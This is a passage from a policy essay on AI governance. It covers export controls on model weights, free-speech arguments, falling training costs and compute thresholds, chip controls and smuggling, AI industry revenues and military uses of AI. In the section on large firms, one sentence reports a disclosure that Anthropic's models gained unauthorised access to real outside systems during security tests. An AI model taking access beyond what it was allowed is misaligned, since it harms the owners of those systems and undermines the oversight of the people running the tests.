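| US order to Anthropic | Licence for two named models | Licence for the same two models | None published | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| China's draft | Licence if the model meets any of three tests | Excluded | Exempt | Still a proposal on 3 December 2026 |

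Neither government claims that an export licence can make a public file private again. The Chinese draft is less clear about the first release of a new model. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry spokesperson promising automatic licences for work on open-source AI, so that companies could export once they had registered. If that covers the first publication of weights, Moonshot AI could keep publishing its models, and Beijing would know in advance. If it doesn't, officials could block the release of its next Kimi model. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for published technology also gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final.

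The public consultation closed on 15 November. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. One part, however, has been binding since 16 October. Companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, and must also register exports that were already under way. Registration is not a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says it is still unclear which activities companies must register, though the announcement names selling a technology abroad, licensing it for foreign use, and transferring control to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk connects the last of these to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the deal was reversed after a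 Chinese security review.

CNAS described the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open weights in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published on 30 October. Some companies have since become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

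It is hard to tell how much of this caution comes from the draft. Alibaba had already withheld the weights of an earlier model, and Tencent's chief AI scientist had said publicly that models would soon be able to do real harm. But the timing suggests that Beijing can influence its companies before passing a final rule. That weakens the argument that a single defector is enough, provided Beijing wants its companies to hold back. It may not want that. According to the Jamestown Foundation, open weights are part of a national strategy, partly as a hedge against American restrictions on computing exports.

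### Whether weights are speech

If the US government tried to stop American companies from publishing model weights, it would face a constitutional challenge. A developer could argue that weights are speech, as the plaintiff in *Bernstein v. United States* argued about source code.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, rejects the comparison between weights and source code. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. A programmer can learn an encryption method by reading the program, but would learn little from reading a trillion weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If that's right, the government could require a licence to publish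 the weights, but would have much more trouble suppressing a technical report on how to train a similar model.

An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's answers are poorly described as messages from one human to another, since even the developer may disagree with them. It accepts that some laws about model weights could still be unconstitutional.

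Rozenshtein's distinction is persuasive for a company that publishes a file so others can run it, but less so for researchers who exchange weights to study them, because for them the file is part of a scientific discussion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is unsettled and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme anyway. Such a scheme should avoid the open-ended delays and lack of court review found in the old encryption rules.

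The June order did not test any of this, because Anthropic had no plan to publish the weights of either model. The Constitution also matters less to the spread of open models than the American debate might suggest, because the most capable ones come from China, where the First Amendment does not apply.

### Banning foreign open weights

American politicians have proposed keeping Chinese models out of the country. After DeepSeek's rise, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would have banned importing AI models from China and exporting them to it, including open ones. Tech Policy Press reported that in the summer of 2026, administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, which they said Chinese companies had used to copy American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP".

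Much of the American technology industry opposed a ban. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, reports that companies signed a letter against it and that OpenAI added its name days later. The signatories argued that every major laboratory uses distillation and that the law should deal separately with anything unlawful. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) considers trade the most plausible reason for restrictions. On that view, cheap Chinese models are like goods that a foreign manufacturer sells below cost, harming American competitors.

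A ban aimed at protecting those competitors could achieve a good deal. Z.ai sells its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, and the government could order these services to stop. It could also forbid banks, hospitals and federal contractors from using Chinese weights. Large companies would mostly comply, because they have auditors and a lot to lose. Governments regulate the internet through the same kinds of intermediaries.

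Enforcement would be much weaker against individuals and small firms. A small firm could run a downloaded model on its own server, or use an American model that someone had built from Chinese weights and renamed. Investigators might find out during a lawsuit or from a disgruntled employee, but they could not search every private server.

A ban by Congress would do very little to protect against hackers. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Hackers who are already breaking the law would not give up a model because of a ban, and the ban may not reach those outside the United States. American organisations that obeyed it would lose a tool for finding their own security weaknesses.

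Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but would not exempt open models from safety rules. It says all developers should reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. A regulator could enforce this requirement before a model's release against an American developer, and perhaps against a Chinese one that wanted to do business in the United States.

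## Falling training costs and the control of chips

Keeping one model's weights secret doesn't stop others from training an equally capable one. How soon they can do so depends largely on how fast the cost of training falls. It has fallen quickly, though estimates of the rate differ by a factor of twenty. But training also needs chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones, which is the strongest argument that AI can be governed.

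### Why a given ability gets cheaper

Training costs fall because chips do more arithmetic for each dollar and because developers find methods that need less arithmetic. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, represent these two effects with separate functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys an amount of compute *b* = f_h(*i*), which rises as hardware improves. Training with that compute produces a model with performance *p* = f_a(*b*), which rises as algorithms improve.

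The chips used for machine learning doubled their computing power per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithms have often improved faster. Training a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better hardware would explain a fourfold drop over those four years, and better methods the remaining factor of about 50. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

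Researchers often express improvements in training methods as extra compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the compute used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency over an older method. If a new method gets the same result as the old one with a third of the compute, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the old method would need that much to match it. This gain is usually called "algorithmic progress", which is a little misleading because it also includes the effect of better training data.

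### Three estimates of the rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring how well each predicted the next piece of text in standard collections. They began with a known formula for a model's error *L*, given *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training data:

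L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, as if later developers had larger models and more data than they really did. The growth rates that best fit the results measure how quickly the methods improved. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This means it falls by a factor of just under three each year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 5.3. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stages in which developers now teach models to reason through problems.

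In December 2025 a group from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind arrived at about six times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods. The group estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta trained several sizes within each family by the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Small errors in *k* change this estimate a lot. One family alone gives a factor of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range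 is 1 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. The paper examines how quickly others catch up after someone first reaches a given capability. For each of a series of scores on a widely used index, it identifies the models that successively set the record for reaching that score with the least training compute from 2023 to 2025, and fits a line through them. The training compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

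Each line rests on only a few models. One line implies a 30,000-fold fall each year and another barely a twofold one, so the averages deserve little trust. The researcher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Yet the critic agreed that 3× per year was too low for catch-up progress, and expected the compute needed to match a leading DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold within a year. These two forecasts are better evidence than the 60-fold headline because they are close even though the researcher and the critic disagreed about the method.

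Catching up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can learn from the leader's outputs. In an early example of distillation cited by Epoch AI, the smaller model kept 97 percent of the original's abilities for about 3 percent of the training compute. The higher estimates are therefore the relevant ones for the pessimistic case, which is about followers. But part of the followers' speed depends on a leader paying for the expensive run first, and on getting enough of the leader's outputs. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress of all kinds, including the later stages of training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The estimate's author, who worked on some of the earlier estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

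### A $100 million model three years later

Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large ones. Suppose a capability takes $100 million of training compute today, and the price of compute stays the same.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
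| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.46 million |
| 16 times | MIRI Technical Governance Team, median | $6.3 million | $0.39 million | $24,000 |

At the lowest rate, a well-funded start-up or a university consortium could afford to train a model that only the richest companies can train today. At the highest, a hobbyist could. If chips kept doubling their power per dollar every two years, each of the final figures would fall by a further factor of 2.8. If the cost fell 60-fold a year, it would be $463 after three years. That figure is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to project a rate measured over two years very far ahead.

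The table covers only the final training run. A developer also pays for engineers, data and experiments, including those that fail, and these costs needn't fall at the same rate. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A newcomer who copies a published method avoids some of this expense, so the table is closest to a newcomer's total cost for models whose makers explained in detail how they built them.

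More efficient training methods also weaken legal thresholds based on compute. Both the withdrawn American rule on model weights and China's draft export catalogue set the licensing threshold for models at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. If methods improve threefold a year, then in three years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the threshold. At 6 times a year it would take 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and at 16 times 2.4 × 10²².

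The erosion could start to matter sooner than that. The largest known training run for a released Chinese model used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size would match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model after about 18 months if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, 11 months if it falls by a factor of 6, and 7 months if it falls by a factor of 16. To keep covering the same capability, a regulator would have to lower the compute limit every year, and would soon be regulating many small developers.

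Whether this is a flaw depends on the threshold's purpose. A government needs to watch only the largest training runs to get early warning of new dangers, and may even have to raise the threshold as more companies pass it. But keeping a particular ability out of circulation requires lowering the threshold over time, so a single fixed threshold can't serve both purposes.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

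Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Suppose a leading company spends $100 million on training, a consortium spends $4 million, and training efficiency triples every year. After three years, the consortium can train the model that the company has today, but the company's $100 million buys training that would cost $2.7 billion with today's methods. The company therefore still has 25 times as much effective compute as the consortium.

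The leader's advantage shrinks only where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better now. The same may be true of dangerous abilities. If helping someone make a pathogen takes only a certain level of skill, a model with that skill remains dangerous even when a much better model exists. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, whereas in computer security a better model can help defenders stay ahead.

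Small developers may also gain less from each invention than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, switching to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but that is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, so the figure is unreliable. If gains do grow with scale, though, small developers would benefit much less than the headline rates imply.

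Training the most advanced models keeps getting more expensive, because leading companies spend their savings on larger runs. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute used for the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, or roughly quadrupled each year. With computing power per dollar doubling every two years, the cost of the largest run would have grown by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Almost no one can afford to spend on this scale. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) said that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years.

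Large amounts of compute also help companies find better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review by researchers at the University of Chicago, who found that the biggest historical advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A country short of chips would therefore probably discover fewer such methods, though it could still copy published ones.

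Falling costs therefore support the pessimistic case much better for old capabilities than for new ones. The leading developers encounter a new danger first and have some time before others can reproduce it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the biggest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

### Running a model, and training it in several places

Running a trained model, known as inference, also takes compute. Older models used roughly the same amount for every word, but newer "reasoning" models can work through a problem at length before answering. A developer can therefore make up for a smaller training run by using more compute each time someone uses the model. Part of the apparent fall in training costs is a shift to inference costs, which the user pays. The critic of the MIRI estimate made this objection, which is a good one wherever an attacker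 needs a very large number of answers.

This argument is weaker where a few answers would be enough to do harm. The critic accepted that current models' tasks cost so little to run that, if those tasks were catastrophically dangerous, the cost of inference would hardly matter. A chip shortage would hold back a large automated attack, but it would do much less to stop a person who needs one correct piece of advice.

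A developer can also spread a training run over several sites. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process part of the data and combine their results after every step. They do this over very fast cables when they are in one building, but connections between cities are slower, so the chips may spend most of their time waiting for data.

If two sites train a model with 100 billion parameters over a line that carries 10 gigabits per second, one full exchange at 16 bits per parameter takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange after every step, they spend 94 percent of their time waiting. If they exchange once every 500 steps, they wait only 3 percent of the time. Researchers have developed training methods that exchange infrequently, usually with some loss of efficiency.

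Spreading a training run across several sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. It mainly weakens rules that apply to single buildings, since a developer could keep every site below the limit. The American government has begun to address this with a rule that took effect in November 2026, which adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" that share work. This is simple once officials know which sites are linked, but finding a deliberately hidden link is harder.

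### Why chips can be counted and denied

The strongest reply to the pessimistic case is that governments can control the hardware, even though software spreads and gets cheaper. Nvidia, an American company, designs most leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. To make its most advanced chips, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the circuits. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. A few governments acting together can therefore decide who gets the best chips. Chips can't be copied like files, so a customer whom an exporter refuses has to find another source or do without.

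Officials can also measure what they control. American rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Officials can add up the ratings of the chips in a data centre, much as they can weigh the plutonium at a nuclear site.

On this view, the controls remain useful even as training costs fall. The performance effect gives the country with more chips a lasting lead, which gives defenders time to prepare. A chip shortage also limits how much a rival can experiment, train models and serve customers.

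Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over chip inspectors because the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change. Eight kilograms of plutonium poses much the same danger every year, while the amount of compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere provides more than 12 million TPP to a company with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If training uses 40 percent of that capacity, the training times are as follows.

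| Number of chips | 10²⁶ FLOP today | Same capability in three years, at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 10.6 years | 143 days | 18 days |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 11 days | 32 hours |

A limit on chips that puts a capability out of developers' reach today would only inconvenience them in three years. Officials can keep the controls effective by regularly lowering the limit, but then they have to track ever smaller groups of chips.

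### What the controls have done since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023. Before that, the first Trump administration had stopped Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, from using TSMC's factories and had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China.

Chan told Congress that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large-scale compute harder to get. Chinese laboratories trailed American ones by several months or more, and he said they had stayed this close partly through efficient methods, smuggling, chips rented abroad and distillation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic. It predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China down, though it accepts that they limit the compute available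 to Chinese companies.

How Chinese companies have obtained chips is better evidence of whether the controls work than their short lag or their shortage of compute. The short lag doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how far ahead Chinese developers would be without them. Chinese companies also have much less money to spend, which could explain the shortage of compute.

One way around chip controls is smuggling, which Chatham House describes as reportedly widespread, with traders allegedly using Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay where they are supposed to be. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they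 gave no number.

By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial Chinese market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States still bars from China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Smugglers were evidently getting some Blackwells through, but prices would not have risen so steeply if they could supply enough chips to meet demand. Smuggling may well provide enough for a particular laboratory or military project without making up for the shortage across an industry.

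A Chinese company could also rent American chips in a data centre in a third country, without importing any. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers access through intermediaries and chips already installed in foreign data centres. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that file monthly reports.

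The gap stayed open for four years after the first controls. The new rule may face a legal challenge, because the department had asked Congress for explicit power over remote access. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, chip controls have an advantage over the encryption controls of the 1990s, because Nvidia can make up for a lost foreign sale by selling the scarce chips to someone else, which a software company could not do with its product.

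### The H200 sales

The US government also loosened its own controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which the Commerce Department published in January 2026. Sales to China could not exceed half the number shipped to US customers, independent laboratories had to test the chips in the United States, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the country.

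*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. The United States allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but each had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

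In early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, and gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products there in the previous quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

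The episode is evidence against the idea that China will take any chip it can get, because its officials turned away hundreds of thousands that their own companies wanted. They were accepting a slower AI industry now in the hope of depending less on the United States later. But it also shows how unreliable a policy of denying China chips can be. The supply chain was as concentrated in December 2025 as it had been in 2022, and the United States approved the sales anyway. Beijing, rather than Washington, was keeping the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong out of use. Those chips could in theory do 10²⁶ FLOP of training in about five days.

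Another weakness of limits on individual chips is that customers can buy more of the weaker ones. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful card that meets the American rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Large numbers of weak chips are harder to combine for training, but they can run finished models.

### China's own chips

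The long-term value of the controls depends on how soon China can make comparable chips. Before 2023, Nvidia had 90 percent or more of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese makers had nearly 41 percent, according to figures Chan cites, and Huawei accounted for about half of that. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon planned to make 500,000 AI chips.

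Each of these chips is much weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei compensates by linking hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work. Manufacturing is the more serious limit. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to print fine circuits in several passes with older equipment, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Chan reports plans to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. He also mentions a Chinese prototype of an EUV machine, but thinks commercial use is probably years away.

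James argues that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. October's prices suggest otherwise, since buyers would probably not pay $900,000 for a server two generations behind Nvidia's latest if a Chinese one worked as well. American chips were still worth a great deal of money and trouble to buyers in late 2026, particularly for training.

Chan thinks the controls probably sped up China's efforts to build its own supply chain, even as they slowed its AI. This is a drawback of denying China chips, and it supports the pessimists' view that chip controls gain time rather than permanent control. It weakens the case for counting chips less, because a Chinese factory is as large and as hard to hide as a Taiwanese one, and its output is just as physical. But once China can supply itself, the United States and its allies can no longer limit compute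 on their own, and any worldwide limit will need China's agreement.

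## Commercial value, military value and rivalry between states

A worldwide limit on advanced AI would need support from companies that profit from the technology, armed forces that want it, and two governments that each fear falling behind the other. In the pessimistic case, all three are obstacles.

### What a limit would cost

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026) lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times that of all of 2025, according to *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026). American securities rules require auditors to check the yearly accounts in such a filing, but not the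 part-year ones.

In April, Chan told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion. They have since raised their plans, and Tom's Hardware put the total at about $725 billion after their first-quarter results. Large companies have also become heavy users of AI. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year. AI has spread less far among businesses of all sizes. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using it had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, with both figures based on the same Census Bureau question.

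| Measure | Latest figure | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Auditors |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Unaudited |
| Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing | About $895 billion | Unaudited |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $725 billion | Unaudited company plans, added up by the press |
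| Fortune 500 companies each bringing Anthropic $100,000 or more a year | More than half | Unaudited company count |
| American firms using AI | 22 percent | Government survey |

These sums make AI much more expensive to restrict than encryption was. The National Research Council accepted that the encryption controls cost American industry at least a few hundred million dollars a year in lost sales. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone took in about $184 million a day. Even after adjusting for thirty years of inflation, the Council's minimum equals only a few days of Anthropic's sales. Closing Anthropic for three months would have cost it about $17 billion in revenue, not counting its customers' losses.

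Anthropic also has bills that would continue during a pause. Its commitments of $895 billion equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that one equipment lease accounts for $125.2 billion of rent over five years. Most customers pay for what they use, and many have made no long-term promise to buy. If a new rule cut sales sharply for a year, customers could leave while the rent continued. Anthropic warns investors that missing some payments could also put it in default on other agreements. With these obligations, the company has to treat a long pause as a threat to its survival.

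### Who would resist

The encryption controls mainly hurt companies that sold software and computers, and those companies lobbied hard against them. A similar campaign against limits on AI would have more members. At the price set for Anthropic's share sale, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Several of these companies also sell chips or computing to Anthropic, so a limit on AI would reduce both their sales and the value of their Anthropic shares.

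Customers would object too. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the legal-services firm Harvey among American businesses reported to use Chinese open models. None of them sells models, but a ban would force each to rebuild part of its service. The spread of AI through the economy weakens controls because a rule aimed at a developer also interrupts the work of companies that have built its model into their daily operations.

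Commercial pressure can weaken a provider's own rules too. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine months of revenue, that is at least $1.6 billion.

Companies don't always oppose limits, however. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make their models safer. Outside shareholders can't easily overrule him, since the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes. But a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals while still having to pay the rent.

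### A few large firms

Size also makes companies easier to regulate. Very few can sign a $125 billion lease, and courts can enforce the law against those that can, as they can against the internet's intermediaries. These companies also have to publish a good deal of information about themselves. Anthropic's share filing contained about 94 pages on risks, and disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, demanded information from Anthropic about product safety and other matters.

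A regulator has still fewer companies to deal with if it starts with distribution. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and those three could apply one rule to many customers. The June 2026 export order took a single letter to one company, whereas an order covering thousands of small firms would have required a letter to each, and some would have ignored it.

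MacCarthy would also regulate open models through their distributors. Under his proposal, a neutral body would set safety standards for cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test models against them. Cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face could host a foreign open model only if it had passed. Like a ban on Chinese models, this would affect most businesses but not people who already had a copy of the model.

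Commercial value weakens limits on AI capability much more than it weakens rules on companies' conduct. Medicines and airliners earn enormous sums, and governments regulate both strictly. Manufacturers accept this partly because customers would not trust the products otherwise. But these rules govern how companies test and sell their products, and don't require the industry to stop improving them. A government could probably make large AI companies submit to audits, pay fines and delay a model for some weeks. It would have far more trouble withdrawing a product for a year if half of the Fortune 500 paid for it.

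### What armed forces do with AI

Military analysts receive far more images and intercepted messages than they can study. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses machine learning to pick out objects in drone and satellite images. American officials said in 2024 that such software had helped them identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In Ukraine, some drones can keep following a target after jamming has cut the link to their pilot. Militaries can also use language models to plan, write software and find weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

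The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to preserve American military pre-eminence. The same month, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Its relations with Anthropic later broke down. The company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and by October 2026 the two sides were in court.

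Chan told Congress that China's armed forces and security agencies had also long sought to use AI for defence and attack. In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces. But China's main national AI programmes aim at manufacturing, health care, research and public services. Chan says that Chinese policymakers want a tool that improves many industries, rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or outdo people at most kinds of work.

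In both countries, the military is one customer among many. A $200 million contract equals little more than a day of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. Governments were the only buyers of nuclear weapons and could keep the whole industry under military secrecy. They can't do that with a product that airlines and law firms also use, so a limit on military AI would have to either exempt the civilian version or restrict it too.

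### Banning a weapon and limiting a capability

Governments have banned particular weapons without banning the technology behind them. A 1995 protocol prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies gave up little by accepting it, because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A ban on all lasers would have ended those uses and disrupted much of modern industry, and no major power would have signed it.

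A ban on weapons that choose and attack people without human approval would resemble the laser protocol, because it would rule out one use of AI and leave armies free to use the same models for intelligence, logistics and planning. A limit on how capable models may become would be more like a treaty against lasers in general, since governments would give up improvements useful to their economies and nearly every part of their armed forces. The military argument for pessimism therefore applies strongly to limits on general capability and much less to bans on particular uses.

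The US and Chinese governments have moved towards limits on how AI is used. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a broader claim by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Such an agreement would not slow AI development in either country. It also leaves open how much involvement is required, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds would still be involved.

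### When restraint pays

A simple model from game theory shows when a state will keep to a limit that it could secretly break. Let *g* be what the state gains by cheating, *L* what it loses if others catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. Restraint holds when

p × L > g

Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating and loses 30 if caught. It will comply only if the chance of detection exceeds 10/30, or one in three. If the gain rises to 20, the chance must exceed two in three. At 30 or more, even certain detection isn't enough. Commercial and military value both increase the gain, so they raise the standard that inspectors have to meet.

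How much a state loses if it is caught cheating on a limit depends on how other states would respond. A large country may not fear sanctions much. The most likely response is that the other side also abandons the limit, which would do little to deter a government that wanted to race anyway.

The model so far leaves out the rival's behaviour. Suppose a state believes there is a chance *q* that its rival is cheating, and that it would suffer a loss *D* if it complied while the rival got ahead. Cheating now has a second attraction, because it keeps the state level. The condition becomes

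p × L > g + q × D

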